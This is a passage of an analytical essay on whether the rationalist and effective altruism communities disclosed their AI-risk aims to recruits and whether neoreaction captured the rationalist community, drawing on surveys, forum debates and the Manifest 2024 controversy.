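In the month LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky told readers that AI was part of the reason for the site. His essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009) begins with a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site that is wider than AI. He argues that many causes, including atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, gain when rationality spreads, because they are hard to support for people who reason no better than usual. He gives as an extreme example his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute), which works on the danger from advanced AI. He writes that after years of getting bogged down, he gave up on the direct approach and turned to "creating rationalists". He adds that many of them will not be interested in his project, "and that's fine".

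The essay also proposes terms on which different causes could share these recruits. While teaching rationality, people should say little about their own cause, even if they think it is the best. They should present it as a cool project, without claiming that it does more good per dollar than any other. Arguments about which cause matters most belong in a separate subforum. If a group won't share the people it recruits, the other groups can stop mentioning it.

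These terms would have stopped MIRI's supporters from turning every discussion into an appeal for MIRI, but a newcomer who read only the general discussions would have heard little about why the site existed. MIRI's backers understood the plan. One of them replied that he had worried Yudkowsky was writing blog posts when he should have been working on AI theory, and that the essay reassured him. But someone who arrived two years later through a post on probability would have had to find one essay among several hundred to learn this. Yudkowsky disclosed his motive early and plainly, though not where every newcomer would see it, so the site was far from being a front organisation.

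### The change at the Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a harder case. It grew out of MIRI in 2012, led by Anna Salamon, and ran workshops on reasoning for paying participants. It had a reputation for being "cause-neutral", meaning it would help people think better whatever their goals.

In early December 2016, Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would concentrate on the fairly small number of people working on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. She thought that AI safety already had plenty of people who said they cared about it, but that it was held back by how well they could think, alone and together. Defenders of the change added that nobody knows what an advanced AI will look like, so the people trying to make one safe have little evidence to go on and need unusually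 good judgement.

The announcement's slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. Salamon meant that CFAR wanted to make people more accurate, more than it wanted to get more of them to repeat that AI is dangerous.

In a follow-up on 12 December, Salamon wrote that CFAR was too small to serve every cause evenly. She promised CFAR would still give students the information they would want from their own point of view, even where the staff thought it misleading, and would not use methods that depended on students not knowing how they worked. General workshops would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent rationality community and partly because it still needed the fees.

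Four days later Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, put the change up for debate on a discussion site. Salamon objected to the wording. She wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential ...", and admitted that she had not worked out how to say this clearly. The formula makes sense if we compare it to a government that pays for pure mathematics because it expects useful technology. The mathematicians care only about theorems, and may well do better work for being left alone. Salamon seems to have wanted the same arrangement within one organisation. But somebody still has to decide which classes to run and whom to admit, and when the two aims conflict, the people concerned with existential risk will be making those decisions.

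Some supporters were delighted and thought the change overdue. Others agreed that AI safety was very important and for that reason wanted CFAR to stay neutral, since a neutral school could attract people who would be put off by talk of AI. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had been willing to go because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be, although the two shared staff and an office. At least two donors said they would or probably would stop giving. One of them had already held back because he suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes, and he offered to give more than before if someone started a neutral school.

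Critics compared the change to a poverty charity founding a neutral school of reasoning, then announcing four years later that the school would mainly train people who treat intestinal worms. A defender replied that AI risk is more urgent than deworming and harder to think about. That may be a good reason for the change, but it doesn't address what people had been told before it.

The most damaging evidence on that point comes from Salamon. In the follow-up she admitted that she had handled matters badly with two colleagues who joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning and denied any strategy of deception. A CFAR representative later wrote that since its founding it had focused on small groups of people who might greatly benefit the world, for example through AI safety. If so, CFAR's public description left out this focus for about four years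 although its leader knew of it, and even two of the people who helped build the organisation had misunderstood its purpose.

CFAR therefore fails the disclosure test for the years from 2012 to 2016. It does better on the other tests, because the workshops taught what they advertised and participants could discover the tie to MIRI without much trouble. After 2016 CFAR was open about its aims. In a 2019 public question session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, the staff offered to explain why they did so much recruiting and teaching for AI alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), and why they would not be happy doing only that. They also invited questions about whether CFAR should take a less general name.

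### Does a favourite conclusion spoil the teaching?

A lawyer who had attended one of the first training camps in 2011 raised the deepest objection to the new CFAR, one that disclosure would not answer. He argued that if a school's leaders all think AI risk matters most, they will be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that support that view. They will also work and socialize with people who agree with them, and so miss techniques that people who think differently would have found. He added that they will find it hard to notice their mistakes, because they may get no clear sign of failure until it is too late, whereas people who work on global warming can check the temperature.

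An invented example shows how much the first of these problems would matter. Suppose a good course persuades 60 per cent of its students that AI is the top priority if that is true, and 20 per cent if it is false. An observer who starts at 50 per cent and sees one student persuaded should raise their probability that the claim is true to 75 per cent. Now suppose the teachers have kept whichever exercises make students agree with them, so that the course persuades 60 per cent if the claim is true and 50 per cent if it is false. The same observation should then raise the observer's probability to only about 55 per cent. The claim may still be true, but the graduates' agreement is now very weak evidence for it.

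Defenders answered that a school learns which techniques work by trying them on a hard, real problem. Most people seldom need probability theory in daily life, and CFAR had struggled to develop its teaching on forming accurate beliefs while it served the general public. One supporter added that AI researchers are biased too, since admitting that AI is dangerous would mean admitting that their own work is dangerous. A critic replied that the same argument applies to safety researchers, because one who decided that AI was harmless would be left unimportant and working on a problem that didn't exist.

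Later events support the worry about feedback better than the worry about bias. Salamon wrote in *Comment reply* (2022) that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped on an art of rationality that helps with problems such as AI risk. Her best guess was that it had met much the same obstacles as the self-help movement. One insider recalled that CFAR kept or dropped classes based mostly on how useful the staff felt they were, and too little on whether they helped anyone make lasting progress on outside problems. The insider also suspected that minor deceptions in the workshops, of a kind most people would consider normal, had made honest conversation harder.

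If the staff choose classes by how convincing they find them, and they all share a belief about AI, they will tend to keep classes that favour it. So the mechanism the lawyer feared probably existed, but whether it did any damage is unknown. A proper test would have admitted some applicants by lottery and compared them with those who lost the lottery, both on questions with known answers and on their views about AI. If the graduates had moved towards AI risk without becoming more accurate about anything else, the lawyer would have been right. Neither side in the 2016 debate offered such a comparison.

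### Poverty at the entrance, AI further in

Critics make a similar charge against effective altruism. They call it a bait-and-switch because it became famous for urging people to buy malaria nets and now puts much of its effort into AI.

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, read the movement's forums for four years without taking part and based the paper on 4,836 public documents. She interviewed nobody, because she expected members to be more candid with each other online than with a researcher. She concludes that effective altruism had two versions under one name, a public one about giving to the global poor and a core one about AI, other threats to humanity's survival and the far future, and that the core version had been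 there from the beginning.

In her account, vague phrases linked the two. "Doing good" can mean curing malaria or preventing extinction. Newcomers took impartiality to mean caring about people however far away they live, while the core took it to mean caring about people however far in the future they live. Someone who accepted the first meaning was already partway to accepting the second. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, drew its recruitment as a funnel that narrowed from a broad audience to a committed core, and aimed to move suitable people down it.

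Some of the leaders' own words support her. In 2011 an organiser of Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty, estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of members cared a lot about existential risk, and that most of the hard core did. The organiser thought the new careers group that became 80,000 Hours should "talk about lives saved with their public face", let committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources there later if a good opportunity arose. In 2013 Yudkowsky called existential risk "the actual plot" of effective altruism and said the rest was useful mainly for bringing people in. Scott Alexander agreed in 2015 that supporters of AI risk charities should be fairly quiet about them in public.

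Gleiberman's dates also cast doubt on the common account that philanthropists start with malaria and slowly reason their way to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Nick Beckstead led its first American chapter and spoke to the press about global poverty while his academic work was about existential risk.

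But the same documents contain a good deal of dissent. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan complained about introductory articles on poverty by people who gave only to MIRI, and urged everyone to name the cause they thought best. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suggested leading with subjects between malaria nets and AI, such as protection against pandemics. By 2019 a guide for local groups was warning organisers that a newcomer who heard only about poverty might later feel misled, and advising them to mention AI as well. These people argued on public forums about how much to tell the public, which is evidence against a conspiracy. But few people who learned about the movement from a newspaper column would have read the forums, so the arguments did not help them.

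Gleiberman accepts that the movement's members sincerely believe they are doing good, including those who moved from poverty to AI. In a second paper, *Effective Altruism: doing transhumanism better* (2023), she goes further and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the project of using technology to take humanity beyond its biological limits. That would mean poverty was little more than a disguise, which does not fit the spending. Money given for malaria nets was spent on malaria nets. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey*, members asked around the end of 2023 to divide the movement's resources gave global health and development about 30 per cent on average. Its actual share in 2019 was higher, according to one estimate.

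The movement's defenders also argue more generally that some ambiguity is unavoidable, because "do the most good" is a broad instruction and people who disagree about whether anyone can influence the far future will draw opposite conclusions from it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025) compares the movement's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and finds "various and contested ambitions" where Gleiberman finds a single project. The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) takes a middle position. He treats it as an empirical question whether effective altruism is esoteric, which roughly means that its followers have reason to keep some of their real aims out of public view. He guesses that it partly is, because people who want to do the most good often have to pursue it indirectly, through more immediate aims.

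Breadth explains why two honest members can disagree about AI, but not why someone who had already settled on AI would write about malaria. The advice of 2011 to 2015 is better evidence on that question than any definition. The charge is therefore strongest for people who joined in those years, though even then the information was available to anyone who looked. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about poverty inspired many members, devoted the final chapter of his 2015 book on the movement to existential risk, though he presented it as a peripheral topic of discussion. From 2016 onwards, 80,000 Hours put AI at or near the top of its public list of the world's most pressing problems, and the charge gets weaker with every year after that. Without full knowledge, the early recruits gave mostly their time and their reputations. A movement known for saving children's lives could get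 a hearing for ideas about AI that would otherwise have sounded like science fiction.

### How priorities change with involvement

Surveys of effective altruists show the pattern a funnel would produce. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses. Global health was the clear favourite when the survey began in 2015, but by 2024 AI risk had drawn level with it. The survey asked people how they would divide the movement's resources between longtermist causes (those chosen for their effect on the far future, including preventing global catastrophes), causes that help people now, and others.

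| Share of resources | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Causes that help people now | 29.6% | 45.8% |

The gap was wider in the 2022 survey, which asked about top priorities. Elsey and Moss report that 47 per cent of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13 per cent only to a near-term one. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26 per cent and 31 per cent. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest by the research group that runs the survey, calls engagement "by far the strongest predictor" of priorities.

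These figures cannot show that involvement changes minds, because people who already care about AI may be more likely to become highly engaged. Suppose that 60 of 100 newcomers care most about poverty and 20 about AI, and that one in six of the first group and half of the second become highly engaged. The highly engaged would then include ten people from each group, even though newcomers favoured poverty by three to one and nobody had changed their mind. Something like this is likely, because the survey describes its highest level of engagement partly as working for an organisation aligned with the movement, and the jobs available there depend on what donors will fund.

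Some people do change their minds. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* found that 42 per cent of members had switched cause since joining. Of these, 57 per cent (24 per cent of all members) had moved away from global poverty, and 54 per cent (23 per cent of all members) had moved towards the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic risks. The survey could count only people who were still involved, so it missed anyone who joined because of global poverty, heard about AI and left.

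We would expect a movement to change causes whether it persuaded its members with good arguments or misled them with good salesmanship, so the change alone doesn't show which happened. The surveys do show that leaders' priorities were further from newcomers' than ordinary members' were. Asked in 2019 how the movement should ideally spend its money, leaders allocated less to global health and more to AI than members did in 2023.

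### Recruitment and trust

Elsey and Moss asked people whether they would have joined effective altruism if it had not been seriously involved in the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57 per cent thought they at least probably would have, and 31.5 per cent thought they probably would not have. Most also said that the movement's ideas had drawn them in more than its particular causes. A movement that had talked only about AI would therefore probably have lost a substantial minority of its recruits, though not most of them. Roughly 600 people took part, fewer answered each question, and people are poor judges of what they would have done in different circumstances.

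The only evidence about CFAR is testimony. One reader welcomed the new openness in 2016 but expected it to make recruitment harder, since people had been coming for the rationality and then staying because of existential risk. Supporters replied that attracting fewer but more relevant people might be an improvement. They also counted the Future of Life Institute as a major success of the neutral years, because Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had attended workshops before helping to found it. Supporters believed that the institute's conference in Puerto Rico had won over Elon Musk, who pledged $10 million to AI safety. The order of events fits their account, but it doesn't show that a workshop changed anyone's mind.

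A programme with a general name can still lead people into a specific field. CFAR set up the European Summer Program on Rationality for mathematically gifted teenagers, and the programme became independent in 2019. Gleiberman counts more than $5 million in grants to it since then from the longtermist budget of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and describes it as an entry point to AI safety careers. The grants are evidence of what the donor hoped for, but not of what the organisers told applicants. What applicants were told matters more here than it does for adults, because a 17-year-old is less likely to look up who is paying for a free summer school.

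There is even less evidence about trust. An anonymous former employee of one of the movement's organisations reported in 2017 that colleagues talked of global poverty, with a wink, as a way to draw people in, and found this disturbing. Sam Hilton, who had organised groups, wrote in 2020 that he had met members who suspected a bait-and-switch. Jan Kulveit, who later led the summer programme for teenagers, joined in 2016 and was happy to find that the movement's core cared most about existential risk. But the gap between its public and private messages reminded him of a church or a conspiracy. Another member took several years to agree that existential risk mattered most, and said he "never felt duped". Nobody knows how common each reaction was, and people who felt deceived had less reason to stay and write about it.

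In a recent survey, 16 per cent of members who were dissatisfied with the movement mentioned too much emphasis on AI, existential risk or the long-term future. Members could object to these priorities without having been misled. To measure the damage from concealment, researchers would have to ask people who left what they thought they were joining.

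## Did neoreaction capture the rationalist community?

Neoreaction began with Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He argued that democracy governs badly and drifts further and further to the left. He proposed replacing it with a world of small states, each with an absolute ruler who would have to govern well to keep residents from moving to another.

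Since 2013, journalists and critics on the left have said that neoreaction has some hold over the rationalist community. They may mean that neoreactionaries took part in the community, influenced its members' thinking, or came to control it. Proof that they took part is easy to find, and people often present it as proof of control.

### From Overcoming Bias to MoreRight

Yarvin was an early commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson before LessWrong existed. He was a critic of the site. On his own blog he attacked its enthusiasm for Bayesian reasoning, and in January 2010 he publicly debated Hanson over futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters choose a country's goals and betting markets choose its policies. A LessWrong user later recalled that Yudkowsky and Yarvin had been enemies for almost as long as both had been blogging.

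LessWrong opened in 2009 with part of the same audience. Its members mostly avoided party politics, following an essay by Yudkowsky on how politics spoils reasoning, but they enjoyed clever arguments for conclusions that respectable people reject, and neoreaction supplied many of these. According to one member hostile to neoreaction, its writers took advantage of this by burying their proposals in hundreds of obscure pages, adding some interesting history and some fair criticism of the left, and promoting the result on LessWrong. They then pointed to their presence there as proof that rational people agreed with them, although they made up a tiny minority of the site's members.

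In 2013 Michael Anissimov, who had handled media relations for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, helped found a neoreactionary site called MoreRight, a name that made it sound like a sister publication of LessWrong. When TechCrunch reported on neoreaction that November, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that LessWrong did not recognize MoreRight as an offshoot or even link to it, and that his own community was "explicitly pro-Enlightenment". In 2016 he wrote that he was actively hostile to neoreaction and routinely blocked its supporters from his Facebook page.

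Critics rightly treat MoreRight as evidence of a link between neoreaction and the rationalist community, since Anissimov, a former MIRI employee, started it. But it is also evidence against a takeover. Anissimov had already left MIRI, and he and his friends needed their own site because LessWrong was not theirs to use.

One person on the right gained more influence through voting than MoreRight ever had. In July 2014 a LessWrong moderator, Kaj Sotala, banned a prolific user called Eugine_Nier for downvoting other members' comments in bulk, including old ones unrelated to the current argument. The user kept doing it under new names, and the site's managers later switched off downvoting for a time, partly because of him. Some of his targets wrote less or left. He never held any position on the site, and the moderators opposed him throughout, but for several years they could not keep him out.

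### Alexander's rebuttal and its cost

Scott Alexander wrote the two most widely read rationalist essays on neoreaction. In the first, published in March 2013, he set out its ideas as persuasively as he could, and many readers found it clearer than anything the neoreactionaries had written. That October he published a rebuttal of about 30,000 words. He checked the movement's historical claims one at a time, including the claim that kings gave their subjects more peace and safety than elected governments do, and concluded that most of them were false.

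In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction*, written ten years later, Alexander called this one of the more fateful decisions of his life. Neoreactionaries mistook his interest for sympathy and filled his comment section for the next few years. Their enemies drew the same conclusion and harassed him. He tentatively decided that the rebuttal had not been worth it.

Alexander also explained why some decent people had found the movement attractive. Around 2013, it was where they first encountered certain reasonable complaints, for instance that rich countries had become slow at building houses and railways, and they assumed that accepting the complaints meant accepting monarchy too. This is issue bundling. In Alexander's account, it ended once other movements, such as campaigns for more housing, took up the same complaints without the monarchy.

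Alexander dismissed neoreaction as "stillborn", a few hundred people on the internet playing at royalism. That judgement now looks partly wrong. JD Vance, who became vice-president of the United States in January 2025, had spoken approvingly of Yarvin's ideas in a 2021 interview, and newspapers now profile Yarvin as an influence on the American right. But Yarvin reached this audience through conservative podcasts and rich acquaintances, long after LessWrong users had lost interest in him. In 2025 Alexander accused him of selling out to the kind of populist politics that Yarvin himself had warned against in his early writing.

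Some critics doubt that Alexander was ever such a clear opponent. In February 2021 a former acquaintance, Topher Brennan, published what he said was a private email that Alexander had sent him in 2014. In it, the writer said he read neoreactionaries for the occasional insight among a lot of rubbish. He added that "human biodiversity", the claim that populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, was "probably partially correct", and asked Brennan never to tell anyone. If the email is authentic, the community's most popular writer kept from his readers an opinion that many of them would have wanted to know about, and he gave neoreactionaries some credit for what he had learned. His rebuttal could still have been sincere, because someone can reject monarchy while holding that view of genetics.

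### Race and IQ

That email concerns a dispute that people often conflate with the one about neoreaction. Researchers have long recorded differences in average test scores between racial groups in the United States. No study has shown that genes cause these differences, while schooling, health and poverty all affect scores. Many scientists regard the genetic explanation as a modern version of an old prejudice, and critics call it scientific racism. Its defenders in the rationalist community say the cause of the differences is a question of fact, and a group devoted to reasoning well should not rule out an answer because it is offensive.

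Interest in "human biodiversity" is much wider than support for neoreaction. Alexander's *2014 Survey Results*, which covered 1,503 LessWrong users, reported an average rating for the idea of 2.93 on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (great). That is just below the midpoint, but at least a quarter of those who answered chose 4 or 5. The organiser known as Screwtape found almost the same in *2022 Survey Results*, with an average of 2.9 and again at least a quarter choosing 4 or 5. The two groups also rated immigration 4.0 and 4.1, on a scale where 5 meant open borders or something close to it, and both rated feminism above the midpoint. So respondents had not adopted the whole outlook of the far right, though a good many were open to one of its central claims.

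Neoreactionaries certainly promoted claims about race and intelligence, but they did not introduce them. In January 2023 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made AI risk widely known, apologised for a 1996 message to a futurist mailing list in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Some community members found the apology evasive because Bostrom declined to say whether he thought genes contributed to racial differences in intelligence, while others thought the Centre had put its image ahead of honest discussion. Bostrom wrote the message 11 years before Yarvin began to blog. The futurists of the 1990s, from whom the rationalist community partly descends, were already arguing about race and intelligence, so the later appearance of these arguments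 on LessWrong is poor evidence that neoreactionaries had changed anyone's mind.

### Manifest 2024

The argument became public again in June 2024 over Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. The company Manifold ran it at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. A week later the Guardian published an investigation that described several speakers as promoters of eugenics or scientific racism.

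Manifest's website listed 57 featured guests, among them Yudkowsky, Alexander and the election forecaster Nate Silver. Critics objected to fewer than ten of them. The best known of these was Richard Hanania, a political writer who wrote for white nationalist websites under a pseudonym when he was younger and disowned that work after a reporter exposed it in 2023. Another was Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who has published a defence of eugenics.

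An anonymous attendee gave the most useful criticism in a post on the EA Forum. The attendee had enjoyed the festival and had good conversations, but thought that the controversial guests had attracted people who came mainly to talk about race and eugenics, and who used hints and euphemisms to find out how receptive strangers were. If that is accurate, the guest list affected who bought tickets, through the same kind of selection that fills tolerant places with people turned away elsewhere. Other attendees replied that they had been there all weekend and encountered nothing of the sort. Both reports could be true, because the festival had hundreds of people and many sessions running at once.

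Austin Chen, one of the organisers, took responsibility. He wrote that he had invited about two-thirds of the guests, choosing notable people whom attendees would enjoy hearing. He had invited Hanania because Hanania had publicly supported prediction markets and run a forecasting competition with Manifold. Most of the programme had nothing to do with race, and feedback form respondents gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the event to a friend. That score is good evidence that most attendees were happy, but it excludes people who stayed away because of the guest list, whose opinions mattered most to the critics.

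A Manifest organiser chose these speakers in public and defended his choice, so nobody had to infiltrate the festival to get them onto its programme. Few of them could be called neoreactionaries. Hanania, for example, is secular and supports free markets and abortion rights. The festival shows that some organisers close to the rationalist community put little weight on a speaker's record on race, or thought that excluding people would be worse. But an invitation to appear beside Yudkowsky and Silver gives a speaker some respectability, so the critics had reason to call this influence.

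### What the surveys show

Members of these communities answer many surveys, which give the best available measure of how many of them are neoreactionaries. LessWrong's index *Surveys* lists results up to 2024 and a further census that opened in December 2025. Alexander asks readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, similar questions, and the latest results are in *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). The main source on people who work on AI safety is *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024), which reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers that Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop carried out for the technology company AE Studio.

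| Survey | Sample | Answer counted, and how the question put it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2012 | 1,195 | "Reactionary", in a second question on politics | 2.5% |
| LessWrong, 2014 | 1,503 | "Neoreactionary", in a long list of labels | 1.9% |
| LessWrong, 2022 | 186 | "Reactionary", with write-in answers allowed | 1.8% |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 558 | "Reactionary", as the label people most identify with | 1.2% |
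| LessWrong, 2024 | 279 | "Reactionary", as the label people most identify with | 1.2% |
| Effective Altruism Survey, 2024 | 2,078 | Right or centre-right, on a scale from left to right | 4.5% |
| AE Studio, 2024 | about 125 | Conservative, as a description of one's own politics | 4 people |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | 5,975 | Favourable view of Donald Trump (4 or 5 out of 5) | 7.4% |

Only the LessWrong rows measure roughly the same thing. In 2023, 32.3 per cent of respondents called themselves liberal, 25.2 per cent libertarian, 22.3 per cent social democrat, 2.0 per cent conservative and 1.2 per cent (six people) reactionary. A couple of those six may have been joking, since two people in the same survey said they were practically certain that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus.

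With numbers this small, the wording of a question matters a great deal. Alexander's reader surveys used to give Singapore as the example for the neoreactionary option. In 2022 he changed the example to the writings of Curtis Yarvin, and the share of readers who chose the option fell by more than half. Apparently many who had chosen it before simply admired Singapore. Wording affects larger groups too. When the 2014 LessWrong survey renamed its "socialist" option "social democratic" but kept the description, about eight percentage points of liberals switched to it.

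An earlier questionnaire for Alexander's readers, the *SSC Survey*, partly avoided this problem by asking directly whether they identified as neoreactionaries, separately from their general politics. It also asked whether they identified with feminism and social justice, with effective altruism, and with LessWrong, so the answers can be used to compare communities within the same readership. In Alexander's 2024 survey, readers who identified with LessWrong were less conservative and less neoreactionary than his other readers, and only five of the effective altruists chose neoreaction.

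The other surveys had similar results. In the Effective Altruism Survey, 70 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left and 11.9 per cent in the centre, while 7.3 per cent chose libertarian. About 55 per cent of the alignment researchers surveyed called themselves progressive to some extent. Berg and colleagues worried that having so few conservatives could cause trouble as the field does more political advocacy. Opponents on the right already attack effective altruism as a left-wing cause.

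Some members nevertheless think that the rationalist community has moved to the right in recent years. One of them pointed to more frequent links to Hanania and similar writers, and to a growing distrust of government. The surveys give this view a little support, since conservatives accounted for 10 of 493 answers (2.0 per cent) in 2023 and 13 of 258 (5.0 per cent) in 2024. A gap that large would appear by chance only about one time in forty if both surveys had sampled the same population in the same way, but the organiser publicised the 2024 survey less and got half as many replies. The share of conservatives was already 4.5 per cent in 2014, so the 2024 figure may be a return to normal.

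### What the surveys miss

People choose whether to answer these surveys, and neoreactionaries might be less willing than others to do so. Suppose that they make up a share s of a site's users and are r times as likely as everyone else to respond. Their share of the answers is then

sr / (sr + 1 − s)

If neoreactionaries are 4 per cent of users and a third as likely as other users to respond, they will make up about 1.4 per cent of the answers, close to what the surveys found. Their true share could therefore easily be a few times higher than the table suggests, but it could hardly be high enough to matter in a vote. To make up 20 per cent of users and only 1.2 per cent of answers, they would have to be about one-twentieth as likely to respond as everyone else. That is unlikely, because the surveys are anonymous and other unpopular groups fill them in willingly.

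A bigger weakness is that a survey gives each person equal weight, while readers judge a forum by its most prolific writers. For example, Alexander had the impression that nearly all the commenters on Astral Codex Ten wanted the harshest possible punishment for criminals. When he surveyed his readers, 86 per cent wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence, and 66 per cent wanted a month or less even for the tenth. On a similar question about homeless encampments, he suggested that people might want the same thing as the commenters but disagree about the second-best option when their first choice is impractical. Still, a visitor who read only the comments would have badly misjudged the readership.

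Visitors to LessWrong around 2013 may have made the same mistake and overestimated how many neoreactionaries were there. Someone who believes a community is full of reactionaries may decide not to join it, even if it has very few.

Surveys are also a poor guide to who has power. Six reactionaries among several hundred readers would matter a good deal if one of them ran the website. The AE Studio survey comes closest to reaching influential people, since 18 per cent of its respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But Berg and colleagues found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, so researchers who avoid the site because of its reputation would not have seen the invitation. Their companion survey of effective altruists shows how a small sample can mislead. It suggested that the group generally rated AI risk below global health and animal welfare,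 but a critic responding to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* pointed out that much larger samples put AI risk close to global health and well ahead of animal welfare.

Surveys also miss people who have left. If left-wing members had quit in disgust, the remaining group would look more right-wing, but a single survey could not show why. The Effective Altruism Survey can match some respondents across rounds. Among those who gave their politics in 2022, 77 per cent of respondents on the left could not be matched to a response in 2024, compared with 73 per cent on the centre-left, 74 per cent in the centre and 85 per cent on the centre-right. Most had probably just skipped the survey. These figures show no sign that the left was leaving faster than the right, although the right-wing groups were very small. No one has published a similar comparison for LessWrong, where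 the suspicion is stronger.

### How the association spread

Neoreactionaries and LessWrong's critics both had reasons to link the site to neoreaction. Neoreactionaries gained prestige from the connection, and one of their blogs published a chart of the movement's intellectual world that included LessWrong. Left-wing critics noticed the site's libertarians, evolutionary psychology and talk of IQ, and found that neoreaction tied these together neatly. Elizabeth Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* examined Yudkowsky, Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land side by side, and readers could easily conclude that all three belonged to one movement.

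The New York Times added to this impression in February 2021 with a long article about Alexander's blog. The article reported that he had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that linked race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about how to help the poor, in a post that was not about race. The article's defenders could cite the email published days later, which seemed to show that his private views on race were not so far from Murray's. Even so, the evidence in the article did not support the impression it gave.

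A separate dispute concerns Wikipedia, where many journalists start their research. David Gerard has been a volunteer administrator there since 2004 and has made more than 200,000 edits. He also maintains the servers of RationalWiki, a left-leaning site that mocks pseudoscience and harshly criticizes LessWrong. In July 2024 the pseudonymous blogger TracingWoodgrains accused him of using Wikipedia to pursue a grudge. TracingWoodgrains wrote that Gerard gave interviews to journalists covering subjects he cared about, then returned to Wikipedia to make sure their articles were cited, and that he deleted large numbers of citations to publications he considered unreliable, most of them conservative or libertarian, while defending left-leaning ones with similar faults.

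TracingWoodgrains told readers that he had strong opinions and was not a disinterested observer. He had taken part in discussions around Alexander's blog for years and was a featured guest at Manifest. Gerard declined to answer the accusations, saying he could not see it as a productive use of his time. He has maintained on Wikipedia that editors should use what reliable publications report, and that if none of them has covered something, the outside world did not care about it, which is a blunt version of the site's own policy. Other editors often agreed with him, and even TracingWoodgrains thought that the like-minded group around Gerard could act together without conspiring.

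Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so anyone can check what Gerard changed, though not why. In 2021, the site's editors barred him from editing about Alexander after finding that he had a conflict of interest. This supports part of the accusation, but it doesn't show that he invented the connection between LessWrong and neoreaction. TechCrunch had written about neoreaction in 2013, MoreRight existed, and LessWrong's own surveys counted the neoreactionaries. An editor in Gerard's position could make a true but minor fact more prominent than it deserved. Journalists who relied on Wikipedia would then repeat it, and their articles would become new sources for the same Wikipedia paragraph. Ten articles that make the claim may therefore rest on only one or two pieces of evidence.

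### Presence, influence and control

Nobody seriously disputes that neoreactionaries were present in the rationalist community. Several dozen people identified as neoreactionaries in the community's surveys between 2012 and 2014, and neoreactionaries argued for their views on LessWrong and in Alexander's comment section.

Neoreactionaries had a real but limited influence on the rationalist community. They persuaded some clever people to spend a lot of time on arguments about monarchy, and Scott Alexander's most admired essay, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), discusses one of Nick Land's ideas at length before rejecting Land's conclusion. They probably made race and IQ an easier subject to raise, although members had discussed it before. They also affected who felt welcome, but nobody has measured how many people stayed away as a result. The share of reactionaries on LessWrong was lower in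 each of the later surveys than in 2012, which suggests that they did not win many converts.

The claim that neoreactionaries controlled the rationalist community fails the tests of capture. Nobody has identified a neoreactionary who could appoint LessWrong's staff, choose its moderators or direct MIRI. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had the most authority in the community, publicly rejected neoreaction, and the site's moderators banned the user who manipulated votes. The investor Peter Thiel gave MIRI more than $1 million and also backed Yarvin's software company, but MIRI kept working on AI, and no one has identified a grant, paper or campaign in which it promoted Yarvin's politics. LessWrong's content also moved towards AI over the following decade, as Yudkowsky had always intended.

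The community does worst on what newcomers can learn about it. LessWrong had no hidden monarchist programme, and Manifest published its guest list in advance. But someone who booked a ticket to a festival about prediction markets could not be expected to know every guest's history, and Alexander's readers in 2014 could not have known what he seems to have thought about race. Some of them felt deceived when they found out.

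The accusation has affected how members behave. Alexander wrote the community's most thorough rebuttal of neoreaction, and it did more than anything else to make strangers think he was a neoreactionary. In 2019 he asked the moderators of a Reddit forum named after his blog to move its weekly thread on political controversies elsewhere, because people were holding him responsible for what others wrote there. A blogger who saw this would have good reason not to rebut the next extremist faction.

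## Why did some groups formed to reason better end up under doctrines of their own?

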